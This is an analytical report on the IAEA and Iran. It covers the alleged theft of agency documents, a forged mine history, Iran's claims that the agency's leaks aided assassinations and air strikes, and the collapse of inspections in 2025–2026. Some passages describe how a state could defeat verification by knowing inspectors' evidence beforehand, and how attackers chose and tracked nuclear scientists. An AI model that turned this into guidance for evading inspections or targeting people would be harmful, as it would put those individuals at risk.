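| When Kimia Maadan dissolved | 22 December 2001 | 8 June 2003 |
| Who did the work in 2002 and early 2003 | The military | Kimia Maadan, under a civilian contract |

The scheme worked for years. In 2008 the IAEA repeated Iran's version, including the June 2003 date, and noted Iran's supporting document. It concluded that the paperwork supported Iran's explanations and was consistent with what it already knew. It partly departed from this view in 2015, when it described Gchine as a potential source of uranium for undeclared activities. The agency received Iran's own files in 2018 or 2019.

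It is less clear how much the stolen reports contributed to this forgery. Iran had declared the mine about four months before the general's warning, and any official could have guessed that a newly declared uranium mine would attract questions. If the papers are genuine, they do support the broader claim that the people writing Iran's answers had the inspectors' documents.

### From a Tehran warehouse to the press

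In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken 55,000 pages and 55,000 digital files from a warehouse in the Shourabad area of Tehran, according to Iran International's *Israeli analysts cast doubt on Iran's promised intel revelations*. The Express Tribune later reported that Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, had said the archive showed that Iran had done more nuclear work than previously known. The memos about IAEA documents became public four years later.

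The Wall Street Journal's story of 25 May 2022 attributed the papers to "a Middle East intelligence agency" in a country opposed to Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amirabdollahian, dismissed the allegations as lies at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, responded on 31 May by publishing photographs and eight files of documents in English and Farsi, according to AFP's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022).

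Every copy had therefore come through Israel, which was then trying to stop the United States from reviving the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Yoel Guzansky, an Iran specialist at an Israeli research institute, told the South China Morning Post that the release was probably meant to influence Washington. Journalists could not immediately authenticate the papers. Some carried official stamps marked "secret", but anyone who could forge the memos could also have forged the stamps.

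A forger trying to damage Iran would probably have included evidence that it was pursuing a bomb, but the published papers didn't appear to contain any. The IAEA's 2008 report, which predates the seizure, records the June 2003 date in the Gchine story and the document Iran handed over, and the archive papers explain where that date came from. This match supports the papers' authenticity, though a forger could have built the story from the 2008 report. Albright and Burkhard checked the Gchine papers against official Iranian websites and IAEA reports and treat them as genuine. Their checks concern the mine's history and can't establish that Iran had the IAEA documents, which in 2022 still depended on Israel's word.

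### The IAEA's own finding, May 2025

Three years later, the IAEA made the accusation itself, in a one-sentence paragraph of its 31 May 2025 assessment. It said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential agency documents, in the English wording that Reuters saw and NDTV published in *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The IAEA added that this raised serious concerns about Iran's spirit of cooperation and could undermine inspections in the country.

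The finding comes last in a list of examples of Iran's limited cooperation. It includes no dates, number of documents, description of the evidence or explanation of how Iran got the documents.

On 9 June, Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, told reporters that the matter dated back "a few years" and that the agency had clearly established that the Iranian authorities had its documents. A reporter asked whether these were originally Iranian papers that Israel had seized and passed to the agency. Grossi said no, and added that the agency received documents from member states and also made its own assessments. He may have been describing what was in the stolen files. If so, Iran could have read what other governments had told the inspectors about it and worked out how those governments knew.

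*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) added that the documents included questions the IAEA meant to ask at coming inspections. Such questions would be the most useful thing an inspected state could steal. However, the IAEA's sentence does not mention them, and the paper gives no source for this claim.

Iran had already replied by the time Grossi spoke. In a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it called the accusation "slanderous", complained that the agency had presented no proof, and demanded that it withdraw the charge. This amounts to a denial, although Iran did not state outright in that paragraph that it never had the documents. Elsewhere in the note, it argued that the whole assessment relied on material Israel had fabricated. Iran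 has also accused the IAEA of leaks.

On authenticity, the IAEA's finding deserves more weight than the 2022 release because the agency can compare copies with its own originals. However, it has not published its evidence that Iran held the copies. The agency has had the Israeli archive since 2018 or 2019, so the 2025 finding may rest partly on the same papers that Bennett released. Grossi's "a few years" sounds too recent for thefts in 2004, but he may have meant the date when the agency worked out what had happened. The available evidence doesn't show whether there was one theft or several.

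How the files left the agency is unknown. A hacker could have got into its network, an employee could have handed them over, Iranian officers could have copied an inspector's laptop in a Tehran hotel, or a diplomat from a member state could have passed on a report he was allowed to read. The type of document would narrow this down, since a list of planned questions, unlike a finished Board report, would normally stay with the inspectors and their managers. If Albright and his colleagues are right about the questions, the files probably leaked from the agency itself or from what its inspectors carried while traveling. Neither the report nor Grossi's remarks that June disclosed whether the agency had found and stopped the leak.

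### Why a secret theft damages inspections

WADA learned of its breach by the day the records appeared online, so it could warn the athletes and change the passwords. Iran reportedly had the IAEA's reports from 2004, but the papers recording this did not leave Iran until 2018. During those years the agency was questioning Iran and drawing conclusions from its answers.

Inspectors learn from an answer mainly because the person giving it does not know what evidence they already have. A false account has to agree with satellite pictures, invoices and other people's statements that its author hasn't seen, and it usually ends up contradicting one of them. Someone who has read the inspectors' file can write an account that fits the evidence. The IAEA accepted the Gchine paperwork in 2008 because it was consistent with the information already available to the agency. An official who knew that information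 would have known what the forged paperwork had to match.

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors think a state's account is equally likely to be true or false, and that their checks pass 95 per cent of true accounts and 20 per cent of false ones. An account that passes is then true with a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 per cent. If the state has seen the checks in advance and can get a false account past them 95 per cent of the time as well, that probability falls to 50 per cent, the same as before the checks. Inspectors who don't know about the theft will still believe it is 83 per cent, and so will every government that relies on their report.

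A verification body that discovers such a theft also has to work out which of its past conclusions depended on answers that the state could have prepared. It can't do this properly unless it knows which files the state had and when.

Physical evidence is harder to prepare for than paperwork. Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin by mid-2004. When inspectors swabbed surfaces there in 2020, as part of the IAEA's investigation of undeclared sites, they still found man-made uranium particles, which Iran attributes to sabotage.

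A second example concerns experiments that Iran declared in 2003, in which a Tehran laboratory had turned imported uranium into metal. The IAEA could not accurately measure the uranium left in the waste, so it relied on Iran's figure. In 2022 Iran dissolved the material while inspectors monitored the process. The imported uranium contained a known trace of uranium-236, an isotope almost absent from natural ore, but the concentration in the dissolved material was lower than expected. The IAEA concluded that the dissolved material included uranium from elsewhere, and that the waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared. It counts the difference as missing. Iran replied that no imbalance existed because the material had been under IAEA seal.

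Stolen papers could have told Iran what the inspectors believed about those experiments, but could not have changed the isotopic evidence. A warned government can, however, clear a site before anyone takes a sample. The IAEA lists five cases of apparent cleaning at sites it was investigating, but does not link any of them to stolen documents. Ordinary warnings may explain some of them. Iran began demolishing buildings at one site, Marivan, immediately after the agency told it what samples from another site had shown. Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, where the IAEA believes Iran made parts for nuclear weapons tests, was cleared and levelled so extensively that the agency saw no value in going back for samples. Iran says the city had taken over the land to build an expressway.

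## Iran's accusation that the IAEA leaked, and the breakdown of inspections

Iran accuses IAEA inspectors of passing its secrets to its enemies, though it has held inspectors' files itself. Its safeguards agreement requires it to tell the agency where its nuclear plants are, and inspectors get to know the people who run them. Since 2010, attackers have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and since June 2025, Israel and the United States have bombed the main plants. Iranian officials say information from the agency helped the attackers choose their targets.

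Over the years, Iran has accused the IAEA of printing scientists' names in reports, passing names to assassins, and filing documents carelessly. These are separate charges, and evidence for one does little to support another.

### The scientists and the 2011 report

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists with reported links to the nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The US government denied involvement, and Israel did not claim responsibility.

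Three of the four were already dead when the IAEA (2011) sent its Board and the UN Security Council a report, dated 8 November, on signs that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to Yukiya Amano, then its Director General, to protest that the report named Iranian scientists. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011), published by ABC News, quotes his letter as saying that publishing the names had "made them targets for assassination by terrorist groups as well as the Israeli regime". He also argued that the agency had broken its safeguards agreement with Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA report threatens lives of Iranian scientists*. Much of the report had reached Western journalists before its release, as The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, noted, so he could object to the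 leak as well as the contents.

This is the easiest of Iran's charges to check, because the disclosure is in a report that Amano signed and the Security Council circulated as a UN document. The Council had asked for the report in a 2010 resolution. The disagreement is over whether the agency still owes a government confidentiality about the name of someone it suspects of working on a bomb. A report on a suspected weapons programme has to describe who ran it, but it could often use job titles and put the names in a separate annex for the few officials who need them.

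The accusation became more serious two months later. On 11 January 2012 a motorcyclist fixed a magnetic bomb to the car of Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, the last of the four, and killed him. Ramin Mehmanparast, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, said that people who had come "under the pretext of inspecting" Iran's facilities had identified scientists and given their names to terrorist groups. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV carried his remarks, and the American blog emptywheel later quoted them. In those remarks he named no inspector and cited no document. Iran also raised the killing formally in a note in which Soltanieh deplored the assassination. The IAEA circulated the note to its members in *Communication dated 9 February 2012 received from the Permanent Mission* (2012).

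Amano asked for evidence that the IAEA had played any part in the killings. Some time after the 2015 nuclear deal, Seyed Yasser Jebrayeeli, a director of the semi-official Iranian news agency Fars, responded by sending him a copy of the book *Fire at Knowledge*, with a letter saying he was "stunned" that Amano had wanted proof. According to The Tower, an American pro-Israel magazine that reported on the letter, the book's thesis was that the IAEA controlled and classified its members' data so poorly that enemy states could obtain the scientists' names and personal details.

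That is an accusation of negligence, and it is easier to believe than Mehmanparast's because it requires only that too many people had access to too many files, not that an inspector worked with assassins. But The Tower's account gives the book's conclusion without its evidence, and it doesn't include a reply from Amano.

In November 2020 an attack outside Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the Amad Plan, whom the agency had named in its 2011 report. About ten weeks later Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna sent the agency its letter on confidentiality, in which it called leaks over the previous two decades a "critical challenge" to cooperation. Ambassador Kazem Gharibabadi, who sent the letter, also threatened to sue over a confidential report that had reached the Western press, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

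Iran cut back inspections that same month, though leaks were not the official reason. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places beyond the declared nuclear facilities. The IAEA has made no such visit since, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran's parliament had passed the law behind the change within days of Fakhrizadeh's death. His killing probably sped up its passage, but the law's stated purpose was to get sanctions lifted.

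### The captured Israeli files

On 7 June 2025 an Iranian news agency reported that Iran's intelligence services had obtained a secret archive on Israel's nuclear programme. The intelligence minister, Esmaeil Khatib, promised to publish it soon. Three days later Fars quoted an unnamed Iranian intelligence source who claimed that the archive also incriminated the IAEA, and that the IAEA had been passing Tehran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence "through secret channels". Fars added that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated. The Russian state news agency TASS relayed the story in *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*.

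Documents showing that Israel had obtained Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA would be the best evidence Iran has ever had for its accusation. Only a limited number of people can read such a letter. If a copy turned up in an Israeli archive, it must have leaked in Tehran, in Vienna or somewhere in between, and investigators could start comparing versions, dates and distribution lists.

On 12 June an Iranian outlet called IranView24 published a first batch of the papers. Two publications sympathetic to Israel, JNS and The Jerusalem Post, described them. The JNS article, *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, first appeared in the newspaper Israel Hayom. Merav Zafary-Odiz, who appears throughout, was Israel's ambassador to the IAEA.

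| Document | Contents | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli request for a meeting with Rafael Grossi | Addressed to him as chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. It mentions "recent developments", which Iranian media took to mean an Iranian missile test | JNS |
| Emails between Zafary-Odiz and a contact at the University of Washington | Her possible appearance on a panel. IranView24 claimed the contact, "Ali", represented the IAEA, without substantiating it | JNS |
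| Records of Grossi's visits to Israel | Already public | The Jerusalem Post |
| Letters and emails between Grossi and Zafary-Odiz | Arrangements for routine consultations | The Jerusalem Post |
| Zafary-Odiz's personal emails, possibly hacked | Her work for Israel's positions and against Iran's | The Jerusalem Post |

Neither publication describes a letter from Tehran or a list of scientists, which the intelligence source had said were in the archive. The published documents do show that an Israeli ambassador to the IAEA wrote to its director general as part of her job. The request for a meeting is older, from the mid-2010s, when Grossi was an Argentine diplomat chairing the Nuclear Suppliers Group and did not yet run the agency.

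Both descriptions come from publications on Israel's side, and Iran may hold papers it has not published. Still, IranView24 chose what to publish first, at the moment when discrediting Grossi would have been most useful to Iran. If it had a stolen Iranian letter, it's hard to see why it would have started with an email about a university panel.

Grossi had suggested that the captured material probably concerned Soreq, an Israeli nuclear research centre that the IAEA inspects. The agency's name would naturally appear in Soreq's files. Israel and the IAEA both acknowledge that Israel gave the agency the archive it had seized in Tehran in 2018, and Grossi says his staff checked that material independently. Iran objects to this exchange too, but in June 2025 it claimed that the IAEA had passed secrets to Israel.

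### The June 2025 war and the fuel plate plant

The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on the day IranView24 published. Israel attacked Iran the next day, 13 June. Its strikes continued until 24 June and killed several leading nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June.

Iranian officials wanted the agency to condemn the attacks and the killings. Grossi told the Board on the first day that nuclear facilities should never be attacked, and he cited General Conference resolutions that call such attacks a violation of international law, but he did not condemn the attacks as Iran had asked. In September he declined to condemn the killing of the scientists, saying he did not believe this fell "within my purview", according to *IAEA’s Releases New Report on Iran ahead of Board Meeting* from Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close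 to Hezbollah. A Director General has reason to avoid judging a war between member states, but Grossi's inspectors had dealt with Iran's nuclear staff for years, and his answer must have sounded cold in Tehran.

Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made a more specific charge at a conference in Tehran on 16 November 2025. He said the first site hit was a plant that makes fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, which produces medical isotopes. "Information about this location was held only by the IAEA," he said, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility*.

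This looks like the easiest of Iran's charges to test, since it concerns a single building and Eslami said who knew about it. But he did not say where the building was. The only fuel plate plant on the agency's list of declared Iranian facilities is in Isfahan, more than 300 kilometres from Tehran, and the agency counts it among the seven bombed facilities that held nuclear material. The agency had mentioned the plant in published reports for years, so its existence was public. Eslami may have meant its exact position inside the large Isfahan complex, or a different building that Iran had described only to inspectors. He offered no document to support either reading. The agency did not address the claim in its June 2026 report.

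### What Grossi told reporters

In 2026 Iran's official protests turned to the IAEA Director General's public statements. In March, while the United States and Israel were bombing Iran for the second time in a year, he said the agency believed that a large quantity of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

In an April letter to the United Nations, Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026) formally protested that Grossi had disclosed "sensitive safeguards-related information" in media interviews. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, cited "the demonstrated misuse of confidential and sensitive information provided to the Agency" and warned that the agency would bear responsibility if such remarks contributed to more attacks. The passage includes no example of the earlier misuse.

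Grossi continued to speak publicly about the location of Iran's nuclear material. In late April he told the Associated Press that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan. He said a large share had been there when the 2025 war broke out and "it has been there ever since", according to Arab News' *Iran’s highly enriched uranium most likely still at Isfahan site* (2026). In June Iran's mission in Vienna protested again that he was revealing where Iran kept its nuclear material, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*.

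These protests have a firmer basis than most earlier ones. The location of nuclear material is safeguards information, and Grossi discussed it publicly, at times during a war. His defenders can point out that American and Israeli aircraft had bombed Isfahan in June 2025, so he was not directing anyone to a new site. The agency's June 2026 report, which the Board made public, also identifies the tunnels as where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Even so, an attacker who suspects the uranium is still in the tunnels becomes more confident when someone as well informed as Grossi agrees.

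Grossi was in a bind. Governments feared that Iran had moved the uranium to a secret site, and he could calm them only by saying where he thought it was.

### The charges of September and November 2026

In September 2026, as the Board prepared to refer Iran to the Security Council, Iran's mission repeated the older accusation. According to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), the mission told the Board that earlier breaches of confidentiality had exposed sensitive information later used to help sabotage safeguarded facilities. It added that the IAEA bore a clear legal responsibility for this. News accounts of the statement do not identify the breach or the act of sabotage.

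In early November, Eslami went further, telling the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had "in effect, become one of our enemies and one of their followers" and was relaying information to Iran's adversaries. He gave no example in the remarks reported by the Cuban state agency Prensa Latina in *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The IAEA did not immediately respond.

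The other two complaints that month were more concrete. One concerned the American reward for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran said the offer could tempt the agency's inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering" for Washington, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi replied in a letter on 12 November that the agency would protect all confidential information, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran did not claim that any inspector had taken the money. Its concern is still reasonable, and a promise in a letter is a fairly weak answer to it.

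Iran also complained about press leaks. On 15 November Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, called the repeated early appearance of IAEA reports in Western media a structural and intentional flaw and blamed it on American and European pressure, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). The leaks do happen, but it is unclear whether anyone in Vienna intends them, because dozens of delegations receive each report. Western media are also not the only beneficiaries. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published a Persian text of the IAEA's November report and called it an exclusive.

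### The case without a traitor

The best argument available to Iran is that a treaty requires it to supply information that its enemies can use as reconnaissance. The IAEA uses this information in reports that state how much uranium Iran has, how enriched it is, and which plants are running. Both governments that bombed Iran are entitled to these reports as IAEA members, and the United States also sits on the agency's Board. The argument doesn't depend on a spy in Vienna or on any of the papers IranView24 published.

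The timing of the attacks adds to the suspicion. Israel attacked Iran one day after the Board's June 2025 finding. On 27 February 2026 the Associated Press obtained a confidential IAEA report that described regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The United States and Israel attacked the next day.

The timing is the weaker part of this argument. Air campaigns on that scale take far longer than a day to prepare, and the Associated Press story, which Newsday carried, mentioned the large American fleet already in the region. The agency had also seen the vehicles on commercial satellite images, which either attacker could have bought. The point that governments can lawfully read the agency's findings is harder to answer. It does not establish that any particular bombing or assassination relied on safeguards information, but no confidentiality rule would remove the problem,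 because governments fund the agency so that they can read what it finds.

### How the inspections stopped

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. The agency stopped inspections when the first attacks began on 13 June, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, after that decision, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which made it harder for the inspectors to return.

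Grossi answered that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran made all cooperation depend on decisions by its Supreme National Security Council, and confirmed this to the IAEA in November. For a few months the two sides worked around the disagreement. In late August the agency twice inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would work after the attacks. Iran would report on the bombed facilities and the nuclear material in them "at the earliest possible time", and the agency would give advance notice of visits to undamaged sites.

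Iran was slow to open its undamaged sites to inspectors. The agency gave notice of visits to four facilities in Tehran and others in Isfahan, but Iran at first admitted inspectors only to the Tehran Research Reactor. It later let them into three more facilities in Tehran. By 11 November 2025 Iran counted 11 inspections since the end of August, and the next day a team was travelling to Isfahan. By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged site at least once, except a power plant still under construction, according to the Associated Press. Iran (2026) cited this access in a diplomatic paper as proof that it had kept cooperating. The Associated Press's November 2026 story in the Los Angeles Times omits these visits and lists Bushehr as the only site inspected since June 2025.

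Iran never submitted the report on the bombed facilities. On 20 November 2025 the Board passed a resolution that asked Grossi to report on Iran's uranium stock, including its location, before every quarterly meeting. Iran told him the same day that the Cairo agreement was terminated.

At the end of January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that applying them would be inconsistent with its essential security. The agency then asked to see the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran had declared on the eve of the 2025 war and whose location the inspectors still didn't know. Iran replied that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".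 On 18 February, ten days before the second war began, the agency offered to examine the plant's design information at an office in Tehran instead of at the site.

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and again hit some nuclear sites. The agency stopped its work for the second time. It later saw damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. In its diplomatic paper, Iran counted at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities between 13 June 2025 and 4 April 2026. Inspectors returned to Bushehr for three days at the start of June.

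Diplomacy nearly restored inspectors' access to the remaining sites. On 17 June Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. The agency kept giving notice of inspections at the Tehran Research Reactor and a nearby laboratory, but Iran refused them, though it had admitted inspectors to both the previous autumn.

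On 9 September the Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council and the General Assembly. That day Iran dismissed the demand for routine inspections as "irrational", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Iran sent the agency a longer legal note on 1 October. Grossi repeated in his 13 October reply that Iran could not suspend its obligations. He also rejected the suggestion that the Board was punishing Iran over old matters, and pointed to the undeclared material his inspectors had been asking about since 2020.

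By then the agency knew very little. Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing the bombed sites, but that satellites could not replace inspectors on the ground, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In his report of 13 November he wrote that his inspectors could not conclude that there had been "no diversion" of the material Iran had declared. He was not accusing Iran of moving uranium towards a weapon, but he could no longer rule it out, which is the purpose of safeguards.

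The agency could not locate or verify Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Grossi estimated would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It also could not monitor another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Its figures for both stocks are estimates for 13 June 2025, the day the first war began, and nobody outside Iran has been able to check them since.

### What the leak accusation contributed

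Iranian officials had accused the IAEA of leaking information since at least 2011, and a spokesman called its inspectors accomplices to murder in 2012, but inspections continued almost daily until the war began on 13 June 2025.

The strikes explain most of the collapse in inspections. The agency halted its own work on the first day of each war. In its letters of February and November 2026, Iran based its refusal on the attacks and the threat of more. By the February war, inspectors had visited nearly every undamaged site and none of the bombed ones. That pattern would be odd if Iran's main fear were leaks, because inspectors could leak information about an undamaged site as easily as about a bombed one. But a government with something to hide would also be expected to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites, because the highly enriched uranium was there. The public record isn't enough to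 tell whether Iran was responding to the attacks or hiding something.

The Board's resolutions did separate damage to inspections. When Iran halted cooperation in 2025, it cited "politically motivated" resolutions alongside the agency's refusal to condemn the attacks, according to Al-Ahed News. The clearest case is the Cairo agreement, which had been producing inspections, though haltingly, until the day of the Board's November vote. Board members could reasonably reply that Iran had already failed for more than two months to send the report it had promised in Cairo. But they gave up a working arrangement for a stronger resolution and got neither the report nor the inspections.

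The leak accusation made it harder to resume inspections. The agency first needs Iran to account for the location and condition of its enriched uranium. That would be routine in peacetime, but during a war, with the US president threatening more strikes, the account would also serve as a list of targets, and Iran says it has reason to think such information leaks. Even a government that fully trusted the agency would hesitate to provide it. Iran has also told its public for years that the agency works for Israel, which must make it politically risky for any official to sign such an account.

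Grossi has offered to take Iran's "legitimate" safety and security concerns into account, and suggested in October that the two sides revisit the Cairo agreement. Stronger guarantees of secrecy could help with the list of targets, but they wouldn't meet the terms Iran has set, which would stand even if the IAEA proved it had never leaked. Gharibabadi, now a deputy foreign minister, said on 15 November that inspectors would not enter the damaged facilities until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. Three days later, Grossi again told the IAEA Board that he could not vouch for the programme. On 29 November, Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*.

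## How to test a claim that inspection data helped an attack

Iran's charge that the IAEA helped its attackers sounds like one accusation, but it has several steps, and an outsider can check some of them without seeing anyone's secret files. It helps to ask four questions, in this order:

1. Did the verification body hold the information?
2. Who else held it?
3. Did the attacker get it from the body?
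4. Did the attack depend on it?

The questions only work on a specific piece of information. A scientist's name, job, address and whereabouts on a given night are separate facts, and people who know one often don't know the others. A verification body may well have his name on file without knowing where he lives.

If the body never held the information, the inquiry ends there. If it did, that proves little, because holding such information is its job.

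The accuser most wants to establish that the attacker got the information from the verification body. Outsiders can rarely find out, because the evidence is in the attacker's files or the body's records, and both are secret. The attacker could have got the information through hacking, betrayal, or a member government's lawful access.

Whether the attack depended on the information is partly a matter of degree. Planners who already know a man's name may still want a second source before they bomb his apartment block. An inspection file that only confirmed what they knew would have helped them, even though they could have attacked without it.

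Asking who else held the information usually settles whether it came from the verification body, partly because public records can often answer the question. An attacker's knowledge of a fact strongly implicates the body if no one else could have supplied it, but is almost no evidence of the source if dozens of people or documents could have.

The inspected state is nearly always another possible source of the information, since most safeguards information starts as a declaration that the state wrote. The exceptions are things the inspectors produce themselves, such as sample results, doubts and planned questions. An attack that relied on one of those would be much harder to explain without a leak from the inspection body.

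### What a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a verification body leaked. In 100 such cases, we would expect the body to have leaked in about 10.

The investigator then learns that the attacker knew a scientist's name. If the name was on a public sanctions list, the attacker would have known it with or without a leak, so this evidence turns up in all 100 cases. Ten of those cases are leaks, so the chance of a leak is still 10 per cent.

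Now suppose the investigator finds an unpublished letter from the inspected state to the body in the attacker's files. Assume investigators would find such a letter in half of the cases with a leak, and in a tenth of the others, because a spy in the state's own foreign ministry could also have copied it. They would then find one in 5 of the 10 leak cases and 9 of the 90 others, so 5 of the 14 cases with such a letter, or about 36 per cent, are leaks.

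The odds that the body leaked are the starting odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if it leaked than if it did not. Here the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the evidence is five times likelier, which gives 5 to 9. A leak is now a serious possibility but still less likely than not. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the chance to about 74 per cent. Five officials repeating what one intelligence ministry told them would not have the same effect, because their statements are not independent.

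People also start with different estimates of how likely a leak was. Someone in Tehran who thought a leak was as likely as not would raise that estimate from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent after seeing the same letter. But neither that person nor the investigator should change their estimate on learning that Israel knew a name from a published list.

### Other ways to find the scientists

Israel says it killed 11 senior nuclear scientists in June 2025, in a campaign it called Operation Narnia. Most of them were easy to identify. The table draws on the profiles of all 11 in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*.

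| Scientist | Sanctions | Other public trace before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | UN 2007, US 2012 | Former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation and member of parliament |
| Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi | US 2019 | President of Islamic Azad University |
| Mansour Asgari | US 2019 | Physics professor, Imam Hussein University |
| Akbar Motalebizadeh | US 2019 | Published with Borji on making tiny diamonds with explosives |
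| Saeed Borji | US 2019 | Same paper, 2009 |
| Asghar Hashemitabar | US 2019 | Associated Press reports, 2011 and 2012 |
| Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber | US, May 2025 | German newspaper report, 2012 |
| Ahmadreza Zolfaghari | None mentioned | Dean of nuclear engineering, Shahid Beheshti University |
| Abdolhamid Minouchehr | None mentioned | Former dean of the same faculty |
| Amir Hossein Feghhi | None mentioned | Professor in the same faculty, deputy head of the atomic energy organisation |
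| Ali Bakouei | None mentioned | Physicist at Tarbiat Modares University |

Zolfaghari, Minouchehr and Feghhi had all published with Majid Shahriari, a nuclear scientist whom attackers killed in 2010. An analyst who started with Shahriari's papers would have found all three without using secret documents.

Iran's own decisions helped create this trail. Records in the archive that Israel seized in 2018 describe meetings in August and September 2003 at which the heads of the Amad Plan split their work into covert and overt parts. The overt part went largely to universities, where it looked like ordinary research, which researchers publish under their own names.

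The archive was also a direct source of names. It places Motalebizadeh and Borji at a planning meeting on 30 August 2003 and contains a photograph of Tehranchi at an explosives test site. According to The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, Israeli planners cut an initial list of 400 names to 100, mainly using the archive. Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues (2026) report in *Killing the 'brain trust'* that analysts then cut the 100 names to about a dozen and compiled a dossier on each man's work, movements and home. They write that the dossiers drew on "decades of espionage", which could include a source in Vienna.

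Some targets had been chosen well before the war. In November 2024 the Israeli military brought together 120 intelligence and air force officials, who drew up a list of more than 250 targets, including scientists, nuclear sites and missile launchers, according to To Vima's *Inside ‘Operation Narnia,’ the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn’t Pull Off*.

### How the attackers reached them

An assassin needs to know the target's habits as well as his identity, and an inspector has little reason to record habits. In January 2010 a remote-controlled motorcycle bomb killed the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi as he walked past. In July 2011 gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad outside his daughter's kindergarten. Whoever planned these attacks had probably watched the men or talked to someone who had. According to The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia*, a senior Israeli official told Channel 12 that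 the earlier victims died on the way to their cars after work. In 2020 the attackers ambushed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh outside Tehran with a remote-controlled machine gun.

These accounts explain how the attackers reached the men attacked in 2010–2012 much better than how they chose them. It is therefore harder to rule out that a leaked name helped the attackers in those killings than in June 2025, where the reporting covers both how targets were chosen and how they were tracked.

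In June 2025 Israel struck the scientists at home at night, when they seem to have felt safe. Israeli officials told The New York Times that Israel had been tracking them since the end of 2022. Their guards carried phones and even posted on social media. The newspaper reports that these phones helped Israel target Abbasi-Davani and Tehranchi, among others. A Revolutionary Guards general had warned Tehranchi at least a month earlier that Israel planned to kill him.

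The death of Seddighi Saber is the clearest case of live tracking. Israel bombed his Tehran home on the first night of the war, but he was out, and the strike killed his 17-year-old son. On 24 June, the last day of the war, Israel killed him at a relative's house about 200 miles away. A resident told Mekhennet and colleagues that he had gone there to mourn his son. Inspection records could not have shown that he would be there that day, because his reason for going arose only after the war began.

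Israel also had people inside Iran. A senior Israeli security official told Mekhennet and colleagues that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, mobilised more than 100 Iranian agents for the June operation. In August 2025 Iran executed a nuclear scientist, Roozbeh Vadi, on charges of spying for Israel and helping it kill another scientist. Iranian spy trials are poor evidence of guilt, but the charge shows that Iran's own authorities looked for the leak among the country's scientists.

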